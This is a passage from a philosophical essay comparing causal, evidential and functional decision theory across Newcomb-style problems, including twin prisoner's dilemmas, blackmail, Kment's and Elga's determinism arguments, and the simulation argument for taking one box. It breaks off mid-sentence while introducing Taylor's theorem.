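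If he is right, functional decision theory may be little more than causal decision theory with extra arrows. But *ACDT* and functional decision theory differ in the case that matters most here, where the agent's twin is beyond its reach and it never sees the result. Armstrong's agent learns about an arrow by seeing what happens after it chooses, so in this case it can draw the arrow only by generalising from other cases, and Armstrong doubts that it would. A functional reasoner draws the arrow because she knows the two programs are the same.

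### What if the program had done something else?

A counterpossible is a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles, and consider this their own theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

An agent who is still deliberating can assign a probability to each possible output of her decision procedure. But if she relies only on probabilities conditional on that output, she is an evidential reasoner who conditions on a logical fact instead of an act. To go beyond evidential reasoning, she has to know which other facts would be different if the output were different.

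Soares and Fallenstein describe an attempt to get this information from mathematical proofs. Their method starts with the best outcome and looks for a policy that provably leads to it, then moves on to the next best outcome if it finds none. Suppose we use it to advise a program that can only output "low", when "high" is worth 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. We can prove that the program won't output "medium". Since anything follows from a false supposition, we can also prove that if it does output "medium", the result is worth 3. The method may therefore recommend "medium".

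The method does better when an agent applies it to her own choice. If it proved that she would reject a policy, it would select that policy, contradicting the proof. Soares and Fallenstein accept that this trick doesn't explain what it means to ask what would have happened if the simpler program had chosen "high".

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. An agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change. The comparison with mathematicians helps while the answer is unknown, but a functional reasoner may be almost certain of her output and still need to consider the alternative. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that we can reason this way even about a proved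 theorem, since we expect elliptic curves to have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false. But mathematicians established that link on the way to proving the theorem, and it doesn't offer a general method.

They also argue that causal reasoners imagine impossible things. In a story that Gibbard and Harper made famous, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day, in a city chosen from a perfect forecast of where he will be. The man could flee to Aleppo for $1,000, and he values survival at $1,000,000. A functional reasoner sees that he will die either way, so he stays and saves the $1,000. A causal reasoner treats Death's location as fixed, so whichever city he expects to choose, the other one looks safer.

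Now someone offers to sell him a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict the coin, so using it would give him an even chance of survival. A causal reasoner turns it down, because he already calculates as if he had at least an even chance without it. His refusal is a strong objection to the way he imagines the alternatives, but it doesn't show how he should imagine them instead.

In practice, functional reasoners need someone to give them the right graph. A causal theorist can at least say how to test a graph, for example by randomly assigning acts to similar people and recording what happens. MacDermott and colleagues note that nobody can yet describe a similar test for logical arrows, even in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

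### When do two things run the same procedure?

A functional reasoner also has to recognise her own procedure when it appears elsewhere. Soares and Fallenstein ask how she would do this if the other version were disguised or written in an unfamiliar programming language. In *A critique of functional decision theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that the theory is deeply indeterminate, partly because "running the same algorithm" isn't a precise idea.

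Suppose one machine works out its answers and another computes the same function by looking up answers in a stored table. If the table's maker copied the answers from the first machine, the table seems to depend on that machine's procedure. If he guessed every answer and happened to be right, it doesn't. The copied and guessed tables could be identical, so the dependence can't consist only in what the machines compute.

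Some programs can coordinate without checking whether they are the same. Arbital describes a tournament in which programs play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play, each one's choice depends on the other's, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that each can prove that the other will cooperate, so both do. A more careful program, PrudentBot, cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against a program that always cooperates. This kind of coordination depends on each program having the other's code.

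Imperfect matches are harder still. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent who does the same as you 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If his choice depends on your procedure plus some random noise, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting is worth 1.8, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. But two strangers might make the same choice 80% of the time only because most people in their town cooperate. The functional rule recommends different choices in the two cases. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious how to model logical correlations more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places.

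Dependence can also put an agent at a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The program can simulate the person perfectly. Knowing this, she writes 9, and the program predicts her choice and writes 1. The program does worse, despite being the better predictor, because it treats her choice as fixed, while she treats its choice as depending on hers.

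### MacAskill's and Schwarz's objections

MacAskill also objects that functional decision theory violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is, roughly, that you should choose the option with the best result if you are certain what each option will bring. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case where this principle matters. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. She starts the program only if she forecasts that the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly forecasts that 0.09% of the people who would refuse will pay.

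People who would refuse therefore lose $900 on average, and people who would pay lose $1,000, so a functional reasoner refuses. She refuses even if the program is already running and she knows that the blackmailer made a mistake about her. She then loses $1,000,000 to save $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because people who would refuse do better on average, a justification that Parfit's islander, who dies to keep a coconut, could also give.

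Arbital's defence is that the worlds in which the agent acts differently don't exist, so she can't be wrong about them and may imagine them in whatever way makes her richest. This is not enough, because if there are no facts about these worlds, the choice between theories depends on results, and critics will ask whose results to count. Refusing is better for the people the blackmailer considers targeting, taken as a group, but paying is better for everyone who receives a demand.

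This objection, however strong, applies to choosing rules in advance, not to logical dependence. A functional reasoner who takes her observations as given would pay the blackmailer and still cooperate with her twin. Neither twin knows what the other will do, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply to their choices.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, is wrong. In one of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So functional decision theory recommends having children, even though he already exists.

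A commenter on *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts this result and says that winning agents act this way. That is hard to believe when the man has already been born. But his mistake is to ignore his knowledge that he exists. If he took his existence as given, he could agree that he and his father run the same procedure and still decide not to have children.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a more recent critique, argues that the theory is too vague to give real advice and that the advice its supporters attribute to it is implausible. One argument in that debate is that a theory of rational choice should tell us which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. One reader of the critique called this distinction tendentious, but that doesn't answer Parfit's examples, and defenders of the theory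 need a reason to judge an act by how well people disposed to do it fare.

Yudkowsky and Soares would like to compare theories by how much utility they produce in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, not on how she reaches her decision. They haven't found a precise definition of fairness. If a machine punishes anyone who acts as a copy of a functional reasoner would, functional reasoners will always lose, even though the machine looks only at behaviour.

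Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, formally measures a theory's performance by what would happen if something like education or government policy made a whole population follow it. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is what Sjölander calls personal decision theory, on which agents should maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility. This measure makes it easier to say what "doing well" means, but it can't show that a twin has a reason to cooperate. A policy that made both twins follow the same theory would be a cause of both their choices, whereas a twin deciding what to do can cause only its own.

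## Can the connection be counted as causal after all?

A twin that sends the million doesn't cause its partner to send one too. But some philosophers think that causal theorists have misidentified what causes what, and that with a corrected account they could take one box in Newcomb's problem without giving up their theory. If these philosophers are right, the supposedly acausal reason is an ordinary causal reason that people have misdescribed. Otherwise, they may only have stretched the word "cause" to cover something else.

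### The decision as a common cause

In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but he came to think that only a poor theory of rationality would leave its defenders complaining that the world rewards irrationality. His argument separates the decision to take the boxes from the act of taking them, which most graphs of the problem combine. For Spohn, a decision is a whole state of mind in which beliefs and desires lead to an intention. It comes before the act and causes it.

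Once the decision has its own node, there are two ways to explain why the forecast matches the act:

```
Eells:   earlier factor  →  decision  →  act  →  money
         earlier factor  →  forecast  →  money

Spohn:   decision  →  act  →  money
         decision  →  forecast  →  money
```

In the first graph, which comes from Eells, some unknown factor influences both the agent's decision and the forecast. The tickle defence then applies, and she should take both boxes. In Spohn's graph, the decision itself influences the forecast, so an agent who chooses at that node affects both the forecast and which boxes she takes. If the predictor is 99% accurate, a causal theorist values deciding on one box at $990,000 and deciding on both at $11,000.

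These are the same figures the evidential theorist gets, but every arrow in the graph represents ordinary causation. The agent gets the million because her decision helped cause the forecast.

Spohn compares three stories about smoking. In the first, which is the true one, smoking causes cancer, so you shouldn't smoke. The second is the smoking lesion problem with a gene in place of the lesion, and you may as well smoke. In the third, the desire to smoke causes cancer, but not through smoking. Spohn thinks a rational person in the third story wouldn't have the desire, and so wouldn't smoke. His graph of Newcomb's problem has the same shape as the third story's, and although people can't usually choose their desires, they can choose what to decide.

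### The toxin puzzle

Spohn finds his argument more convincing in a puzzle that Kavka invented in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A machine will read your intentions at midnight, and she will pay based on that reading, whatever you do at noon. By noon you will have no reason to drink the toxin, and you know this now, so it is hard to see how you could intend to drink it.

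The scientist asked you to decide before midnight. A decision made then causes both the machine's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness. If you don't decide until noon, your decision comes too late to affect the machine, and you should refuse the toxin. Spohn says that being decided includes intending not to reconsider, so if you really decided last night, you drink at noon without giving it any more thought.

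This gives you a good causal reason to decide before midnight, but it is less clear that you have a reason to drink. If you do stop to think at noon, the machine has already taken its reading, and drinking will only make you ill. Spohn can say that you hadn't really decided, but that is a point about the word "decided" and doesn't make drinking worthwhile. Parfit would say that it was rational to form the intention and is irrational to carry it out, as with his islander's disposition to ignore threats.

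### An arrow from the act to the past

Most decision theorists don't draw the decision separately, so Spohn has to explain what their simpler graphs should look like. When you delete a common cause from a graph, its effects are still correlated, so you would usually draw an arrow from the earlier effect to the later one. In Newcomb's problem, that arrow would run from the forecast to the act. Causal theorists then cut every arrow that leads into an act, which would leave nothing to represent the common cause.

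If the forecast came after the act, though, the new arrow would run from the act to the forecast, and the cut would not remove it. Spohn sees no reason why timing should make this difference, since the decision causes both events either way. He therefore always draws the arrow from the act, even when it points into the past. He calls it a "shadow arrow", which stands for the missing common cause, not for backwards causation.

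Spohn denies that this makes him an evidential theorist. He counts a correlation only when the agent's own decision produces it, so he advises the smoker with the gene to smoke.

Spohn admits that his account may have one weak point. In the usual story, the agent first hears about the boxes when she is standing in front of them. Nothing she decides then can affect the forecast, unless she is a simulation the predictor is running. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, simply by being rational, and that she discovers this by deliberating. In the same way, you have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa, though you may never have thought about it.

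I think this is a serious weakness. If she was already committed, the commitment has already had its effect on the forecast, and choosing now adds nothing to that effect. If she is still undecided, she is deciding after the forecast, and Eells's graph is the right one. Spohn has found a real causal reason for deciding early, but causal theorists already recognise it as a reason for commitment.

His graph does not help with the software twins either. Each twin makes its own decision, and their shared program causes both, so the program corresponds to Eells's earlier factor. A single decision could go at the top of the graph only if the twins were making the same decision in two places. Functional theorists claim that they are, but this claim needs more than ordinary causal arrows.

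Another example shows how much can depend on where one places the decision. In *Newcomb’s Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, Gallow describes an evil genius who has poisoned one of two vials. You must drink one of them. She tried to poison the one you would choose, and her predictions are right 60% of the time. For a small fee, you can let a coin decide, and she can't predict the coin.

Suppose you first choose between paying for the coin and leaving the choice of vial to your later self, a minute from now. Under causal decision theory, you should pay, because leaving the choice raises your risk of death from 50% to 60%. But if the coin and the two vials are all options now, you should not pay under the theory, just as you should not pay for the random coin in Damascus. James Joyce defends this difference, while Gallow struggles to find a good reason for it. Under the theory, the correlation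 between your act and the poison doesn't count when you are choosing that act now, but it counts as an effect when you are deciding what your later self will do. Spohn's argument also depends on moving the decision to an earlier time.

### Is a choice an intervention?

Meek and Glymour suggested a different way to bring the two theories together, and Reuben Stern has developed it. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (Stern 2016) describes an intervention on a variable as an outside cause that sets its value independently of its usual causes, like the hand that pushes down the barometer's needle. Stern asks whether a choice is also an intervention on what one does.

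Gallow explains the idea with a version of Newcomb's problem in which you already hold a sealed envelope from the evil genius. It contains a cheque for £1,000,000 if she predicted that you would pay her £1,000, and a cheque for £1,000 if she predicted that you wouldn't. She is right 60% of the time. You care only about how much of her money you end up with, so an evidential theorist who thinks her choice is as predictable as anyone's calculates:

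```
V(pay)   =  0.6 × £1,000,000  +  0.4 × £1,000  −  £1,000  =  £599,400
V(keep)  =  0.4 × £1,000,000  +  0.6 × £1,000             =  £400,600
```

If the agent's choice is an intervention, it doesn't depend on what the genius saw when scanning her brain years ago. The choice is then no evidence about the cheque, so even an evidential theorist should keep the £1,000. Stern concludes that the two sides disagree about the nature of choice, not the principles of rational choice. He can also explain why the genius is right about most people. On his account, people are unpredictable to the extent that the norms of practical rationality apply to them, so the agent may be one of the few whose decision the genius couldn't foresee.

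Gallow objects that only evidential theorists need to know whether their choices are predictable. Causal theorists keep the £1,000 whether or not the genius could foresee their choice, so their dispute with evidential theorists can't be about predictability. This seems right. Stern has found a factual question whose answer determines what evidential theorists should do.

A software twin can't act from outside its program, so it can't reasonably regard its choice as an intervention, and an evidential theorist should still cooperate. A causal theorist never claimed that the choice really comes from outside, so she will still take the thousand. Neither position makes the reason to cooperate a causal one.

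### Causation from the agent's point of view

Huw Price would change what we mean by a cause. Gallow reports that Price and Yang Liu ask whether it is rational to do one thing for the sake of another because the first causes the second, or whether the first causes the second because it is rational to do it for the sake of the second. They call this the Euthyphro question for causalists. Most causal theorists would give the first answer, but Price and Liu give the second.

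Their answer belongs to the agency theory of causation, according to which C causes E if it would be rational to bring about C when you wanted only E. Pressing a switch causes the light to come on because it would be rational to press it if you wanted only light. Pushing down a barometer's needle doesn't cause storms, since that wouldn't be a rational way to get one. On this view, causation is something like colour, which depends partly on the people who see it. An agent who is deciding what to do sees some events as means to others, and projects this relation onto the world.

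Now suppose you only want the opaque box to contain a million. If taking one box is a rational way to achieve that, then taking one box causes the predictor to have put the million there. Causal decision theory would then recommend taking one box, as evidential decision theory does. Likewise, if it is rational for a twin to send the million so that its partner will send one, then sending it causes the partner to do the same. After playing often enough, Armstrong's learning agent draws an arrow from its choice to the forecast, and it could call that arrow causal too.

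But we can't use this definition to find out whether taking one box is rational, because we have to know that before we can say what taking one box causes. A two-boxer who accepted the agency theory would say that taking one box isn't a rational way to get the million, and therefore doesn't cause it. One-boxers and two-boxers would disagree about what causes the million because they already disagree about which choice is rational.

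A story in Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* shows this happening. Santa has left two presents, one for you and one for your sister, and one contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on one of them, and an oracle who can see the future tells you that the present with the sticker will contain the toy. A philosopher named Roberts argues that putting the sticker on your own present is a rational way to get the toy, and concludes that doing so causes Santa to have given it to you. Gallow takes it for granted that this conclusion is wrong, and says that a causal theorist has no reason to prefer either present for the sticker. They disagree about causation here because they disagree about whether you have a reason to put the sticker on your own present.

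If the agency theory is true, part of the dispute becomes verbal. Joyce defines Newcomb's problem so that the choice can't cause the forecast. On his definition, Price and Liu's case isn't a Newcomb problem, and he could agree with them about what to do in it. But someone facing the two boxes still has to decide whether to take both. The agency theory makes the twin's reason causal only in name. It also weakens the causal theorist's position, though, because she can no longer argue that taking one box is pointless because it doesn't cause the million, since on this theory the act would fail to be a cause because it was pointless.

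### Does a conditional causal theory become evidential?

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington proposed a causal theory that uses the word "cause" directly. Her theory weights each outcome by how likely the act is to influence it causally, given that the agent does the act:

```
Value(A)  =  sum over outcomes C of  P(A causally influences C | A) × u(C)
```

Mohajeri (2023), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, argues that this formula always gives the evidential theorist's answer. His main example is the smoker's gene. A long life is worth 10 and a short one is worth 0, and the pleasure of smoking adds 1 to either. The agent thinks she has a 60% chance of cancer if she smokes and a 20% chance if she quits.

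One of the possible outcomes is a short life with the pleasure of smoking. Smoking doesn't shorten the agent's life in this story, but it does give her the pleasure. Mohajeri therefore says that it influences the outcome as a whole, and the values are:

```
Value(smoke)  =  0.6 × 1  +  0.4 × 11  =  5
Value(quit)   =  0.2 × 0  +  0.8 × 10  =  8
```

So the theory tells her to quit, just as it would if smoking were really dangerous. Edgington meant it to tell her to smoke. Mohajeri's general argument goes like this:

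1. If an act influences an outcome and the agent does the act, the outcome happens. So, given the act, the outcome is at least as likely as the act's influencing it.
2. If an act influences one part of an outcome, and the act and the outcome both happen, then the act influences the outcome.
3. Suppose every outcome includes something that the act influences. Then, by step 2, whichever outcome follows the act is one that the act influenced. The two probabilities in step 1 are therefore equal, and Edgington's weights are the same as P(C | A).
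4. Any decision can be described in this way, because almost every act has some effect that we can add to the description of each outcome. Adding a detail that the agent doesn't care about shouldn't change her evaluation.

Mohajeri also gives a shorter argument that doesn't use step 2. The evidential weights add up to 1. By step 1, none of Edgington's weights can be larger than the matching evidential weight. If any were smaller, her weights would add up to less than 1, and her formula wouldn't give an average.

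Edgington's own figures for the gene case are 11 for smoking and 0 for quitting. She got 11 by giving a short life a weight of 0, since smoking doesn't cause it, and giving all the weight to a long life. But smoking doesn't cause a long life either, so she could equally have given that a weight of 0 and put all the weight on a short life, which would have made the figure for smoking 1. When Mohajeri wrote to her about this, Edgington agreed that her method wasn't a proper way to average the outcomes, and hoped to find one that fitted her general claims.

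A causal theorist should reject step 2, or at least deny that this kind of influence is what matters. If I light a candle during an eclipse, I influence one part of the event "an eclipse with a candle burning", but not the eclipse itself. By the same reasoning, a software twin that sends the million would influence the outcome "I send a million and receive one" just by sending. The million it receives would then count in favour of sending, although nothing the twin did helped cause it to receive that million. This treats an evidential reason as a causal one without finding a new cause.

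The older causal theories avoid the problem because their weights don't depend on the act. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, sets out Lewis's formula, which weights each dependency hypothesis by its unconditional probability. In the gene case there are two hypotheses: the agent will get cancer whatever she does, or she won't get it whatever she does. If c is the probability of the first, then:

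```
U(smoke)  =  c × 1  +  (1 − c) × 11  =  11 − 10c
U(quit)   =  c × 0  +  (1 − c) × 10  =  10 − 10c
```

Smoking is better by 1 for every value of c. Mohajeri's argument works well against Edgington's formula, and his second argument is a problem for anyone who wants to revise that formula. But his argument doesn't apply to Lewis's theory or show that causal theorists in general are evidential theorists without realising it.

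### Betting on the laws of nature

Lewis's theory requires a clear line between the facts an act might change and those it does not affect. Determinism makes this line harder to draw. In Ahmed's bet on the past, for example, the option with the better effects is certain to lose money. Kment discusses another of Ahmed's cases, in which you say whether a theory is true.

Call the theory L. It is deterministic, and you have excellent evidence for it. You can either assert L or deny it, and all you want is to say something true. Obviously, you should assert it. But suppose you reason as causal theorists usually do, by keeping the past as it was and asking what would happen if you acted differently:

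1. Take any case in which you would be right if you asserted L. In that case, L and the past together guarantee that you assert L.
2. Suppose that you denied L instead, with the same past. L and that past would have made you assert it, so L must be false.
3. Then your denial would be true.

So however good your evidence for L is, the causal formula never ranks asserting L above denying it.

One response is to hold the laws fixed instead and let the past differ slightly. This gives the right answer about L and about Ahmed's bet on the past. But Kment describes another bet that poses a problem for this response, a bet on whether the laws of nature, whatever they are, combine with the actual state of the world yesterday to guarantee that you won't raise your arm.

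| | Guaranteed not to raise it | Not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Don't raise it | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

The payoffs and the difficulty are the same as in Ahmed's bet on the past. If you hold the laws fixed, raising your arm looks better in both columns of the payoff table, but under determinism it is certain to lose money. Someone can offer the causal theorist a bet on whichever facts she holds fixed.

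### Elga's proof

Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022) extends the difficulty to every "suppositional" decision theory. These theories evaluate an act by supposing that the agent does it and then averaging over what might be the case. Causal and evidential decision theory both do this, but they suppose the act in different ways. Fusco presents the proof, which uses two bets.

Let D be a deterministic theory that you are confident is true. Let H be the claim that the past was such that, if D is true, you will raise your hand. In the first bet, you win a prize if you raise your hand and D is true, or if you don't raise it and D is false. It seems you should raise your hand. The second bet is a Newcomb problem. You get $1,000,000 if H is true, plus a small bonus if you don't raise your hand. You can't affect the past, so a causal theorist takes the bonus.

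The letters in this table are the probabilities of the four possible combinations, on the supposition that you do each act:

| | H true, D true | H true, D false | H false, D true | H false, D false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Suppose you don't | 0 | d | e | f |

The two zeros are there because H and D together guarantee that you raise your hand, while D without H guarantees that you don't. A causal theorist who wants both of the natural answers needs:

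```
First bet, raising is better:                               a > d + f
Second bet, not raising is better, however small the bonus: d ≥ a + b

Together:                                                   a > a + b + f
```

The last line is impossible, because b and f can't be negative. According to Elga, causal theorists must either give up one of the two answers or stop using suppositional theories.

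A causal theorist could instead leave the probabilities of H and D unchanged, whatever she supposes herself to do, so that the zeros become positive numbers. She would then bet on D and also take the bonus. But she would be giving weight to a case in which D is true, the past and D guarantee that she raises her hand, and she doesn't raise it. Critics of functional decision theory object that it asks agents to suppose the impossible, and she would be open to the same objection.

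### Replies on behalf of causal theorists

Fusco objects that Elga's proof assumes you bring the same probabilities to both bets. She compares the laws of nature to a reliable predictor, and points out that people facing predictors have to keep revising their beliefs. In Death in Damascus, as you become more inclined to go to Aleppo, you should become more confident that Death will be waiting there. Similarly, when you learn the prizes, you may expect to raise your hand in the first bet but not in the second, which changes how likely you think H is. The letters in the table can then have different values in the two bets, which removes the contradiction.

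This is a good answer to a proof that compares two decisions, but Kment's argument about L involves only one decision and requires only one set of probabilities. If a causal theorist holds the past fixed, she still has no reason to prefer asserting L to denying it, however much she revises her beliefs. Dropping the assumption of shared probabilities makes both natural answers possible, but she also needs a way of supposing acts that leads to those answers.

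Gallow offers causal theorists a more general way to explain away troublesome intuitions. Suppose a left box and a right box always contain the same amount. Both contain $100 if an infallible predictor forecast that you would take the left box, and $10 if she forecast that you would take the right. An evidential theorist would pay up to $90 to take the left box, but Gallow thinks a causal theorist should be indifferent between the boxes. By leaning towards the left box, you can make yourself confident that there is $100 in each, but you can't put any money there. People who feel they should take the left box are confusing control over their beliefs with control over the world. Gallow suggests imagining a friend who can see into the boxes. Whatever the friend sees, there is no point in paying extra for the left one.

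A causal theorist could say the same about Ahmed's bet on the past, although Gallow isn't discussing determinism here. The friend would then know whether the past and the laws determine that you will take the second bet. If they do, the friend can see that the first bet pays $10 and the second only $1, and so would recommend the first. But the friend also knows that you will take the second bet, and that nobody with your past could take the first while the laws hold, so it is hard to give this advice much weight. Advice from someone who has seen what a merely reliable predictor put in the boxes is more useful, because either choice is still possible given what that person knows.

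### Kment's mixed theory

According to Kment, an act is worth choosing to the extent that things are likely to turn out well if you do it and the "unaffected facts" stay as they are. These are all the facts that your decision doesn't causally influence. He thinks it is a mistake to ask instead what the act is likely to cause. He adds that, when you evaluate an act, you should assume that the unaffected facts allow you to do it.

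This assumption makes little difference if the unaffected facts leave your choice open. They allow every option, so assuming that they allow one in particular tells you nothing about them, and you should reason as a causal theorist does. But if they determine your choice, they allow only one option. To assume that they allow you to take one box is then to assume that they are facts of the sort that lead to your taking one box. In that case, you should reason as an evidential theorist does. If you aren't sure whether they determine your choice, you take a weighted average of the two values:

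```
U(A)  =  w × (evidential value of A, if the facts determine the choice)
         +  (1 − w) × (causal value of A, if they don't)
```

The weight w depends on how likely you think it is that the unaffected facts determine what you do. In Ahmed's bet, you are certain that they do, so you take the second bet and win $1.

Even a small w can change which choice is better in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not the facts determine your choice. The evidential part of the sum favours one box by $979,000, and the causal part favours both boxes by $1,000. Taking one box is better if w is above about 0.1%, so a causal theorist who thought there was one chance in 500 that the past determined her choice would have to take only one box. Kment accepts that he disagrees with ordinary causal decision theory about some Newcomb problems, and he rejects the dominance principle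 that supports taking both boxes in them.

On Kment's theory, the software twins should also cooperate. Their program and inputs are unaffected facts that determine what each of them does, so w is 1. Kment uses causation to pick out the facts that a twin should hold fixed, and then treats the twin's choice as evidence about what those facts are. He doesn't say that one twin causes the other to send. His theory therefore gives a new explanation of the reason to cooperate, rather than just renaming it, but doesn't make it a causal reason.

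One drawback is that someone sure that the unaffected facts determine her choices has to follow evidential decision theory in every case. She would pay the XOR blackmailer, because if the facts allow her to pay after receiving the letter, her house is sound. She would stop paying if she became convinced that the facts left her choice open, even though that seems to have little to do with whether her house has termites.

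For the same reason, the theory's advice to twins is sensitive to small changes in the case. Suppose each twin's decision involved a little real chance, so that nothing beforehand settled it, but their choices still matched 99.9% of the time. Under the theory, the twins would then have to reason causally and take the thousand. It is hard to see why so little chance should remove a reason worth nearly a million dollars.

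## What if you might be the predictor's simulation?

Causal theorists can take one box without changing their theory if they are unsure whether they are the predictor's simulation. Suppose the predictor forecasts the agent's choice by running a detailed simulation of her, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. The simulated agent has the agent's memories and seems to see the same two boxes, so it can't tell that it is a simulation. The agent therefore can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. She may know exactly how the game works and still not know which of the two agents she is, which philosophers call self-locating uncertainty.

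### A causal reason to take one box

If she is the original, the opaque box is already full or empty, and leaving the transparent one costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, the predictor hasn't filled the box yet, and her choice determines whether the original will find a million in it. Let s be her probability of being the simulation, and suppose that she cares only about how much the original wins:

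```
U(one box) − U(both)  =  s × $1,000,000  −  (1 − s) × $1,000
```

When s is one half, taking one box is better by $499,500. It is better whenever s is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

The simulated choice comes before the predictor fills the box and affects its contents in the ordinary way, so the argument requires no backward causation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, contrast this with functional decision theory and Spohn's view, on which the agent's decision affects both the forecast and what she does at the boxes. In the simulation argument, her decision affects only one of these, and she doesn't know which.

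The argument also weakens the appeal to a friend who can see into the boxes and advises taking both. That advice is good for the original agent. But if the agent is the simulation, her friend is simulated too, and there is nothing in the real box yet.

### Who thought of it first?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published the argument in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, and asked readers to tell him if anyone had made it before. Radford Neal reports in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) that he wrote a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. He credits Aaronson and a blogger called Count Iblis, who wrote about it in December 2005, with finding it independently. Neal therefore seems to have had the idea first, in about 1986, though Aaronson published it before him.

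### Does a predictor have to simulate?

Neal says he would find the case for taking both boxes convincing if he didn't ask how the predictor could be so accurate. Because any of a person's memories might affect a difficult choice, he thinks a reliable predictor would have to measure her brain in great detail and run her mental processes on a very powerful computer. If functionalism is true, meaning that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, that computer would contain a second conscious being. Neal objects that people accept the fantastic predictor and then reason as though the world were otherwise normal.

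Aaronson makes a similar argument with an example. A player deciding whether to take one box or both remembers a counsellor called Andrew who told him off for hiding a candy bar at Camp Kirkville. He counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Anything in his past could settle the choice in this way, so anyone who could predict the choice reliably could predict everything else about him. Aaronson concludes that the predictor must be running a copy of the player.

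People could choose like this, but most don't. One of Aaronson's readers objected that the predictor needs to forecast only one choice, which might involve only a small part of the brain. The same reader later made the better point that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether each player had heard of it and accepted it. Players would then take one box because they thought they might be simulations, even though nobody was simulating them.

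Aaronson replies by defining "you" as anything that suffices to predict your behaviour. But if a short questionnaire predicted my choice of boxes, I wouldn't think I might be the questionnaire. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor who relies on the agent's genes, which are even harder to mistake for a copy of her. If she knows the predictor works like this, s is zero, and a causal reasoner takes both boxes.

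An agent who doesn't know the predictor's method needs only a slight suspicion that she is a simulation. Suppose she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the predictor simulates people, and a one in ten chance that a simulation would have experiences like hers. That gives a 1% chance that such a simulation exists. Her own chance of being one is between 0.5% and 1%, depending on how she counts, which is well above the 0.1% she needs.

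### Counting the copies

Cooper and colleagues show why the counting is controversial, using the example of a predictor who is only 75% accurate because she first tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she fills the box or leaves it empty at random. If it lands tails, she simulates the agent and acts on the result.

This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and on the second waking she doesn't remember the first. "Halfers" say that when she wakes, she should think the probability of heads is one half, because the coin is fair and she was certain to wake at least once. "Thirders" say one third, because over many repetitions, about a third of her wakings would follow heads.

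Thirders follow the self-indication assumption. Under the version relevant here, an agent's probability of being in a situation should be proportional to the expected number of agents in that situation who might be her.

| Situation | Expected number of agents | Thirder's probability | Halfer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, original | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tails, original | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
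| Tails, simulation | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Against this predictor, both kinds of causal reasoner take one box. The thirder expects to gain about $332,667 by doing so, and the halfer $249,250. They can disagree when the predictor is much less accurate. Let r be the probability that the predictor simulates the agent instead of choosing at random, so that her accuracy is (1 + r)/2. A thirder takes one box when r is above 0.1%, or an accuracy above 50.05%. Above that same accuracy, people who take one box win more on average. A halfer takes one box only when r is above about 0.2%, or an accuracy above about 50.1%. If the predictor is 50.07% accurate, the halfer takes both boxes and wins $500,300 on average, but a policy of taking one box would win $500,700.

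### Taylor's theorem

The thirder's success in this example is an instance of a general result. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) proves it for agents who remember nothing of their earlier choices. (UDT is updateless decision theory, CDT is causal decision theory and SIA is the self-indication assumption.) In each state of a memoryless environment, the agent makes an observation and acts on it, and her action leads to another state or ends the game. Several states may produce the same observation, and she must follow the same policy in all of them. Newcomb's problem fits this description if the predictor runs a copy of the agent, because the copy and the original observe the same thing.

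Taylor shows that the policy with the highest expected utility overall is always one that a causal reasoner could endorse, as long as she uses the self-indication assumption. To endorse a policy, she assumes that she follows it on every other occasion and finds that she can't do better by departing from it on this one. The proof goes roughly like this:

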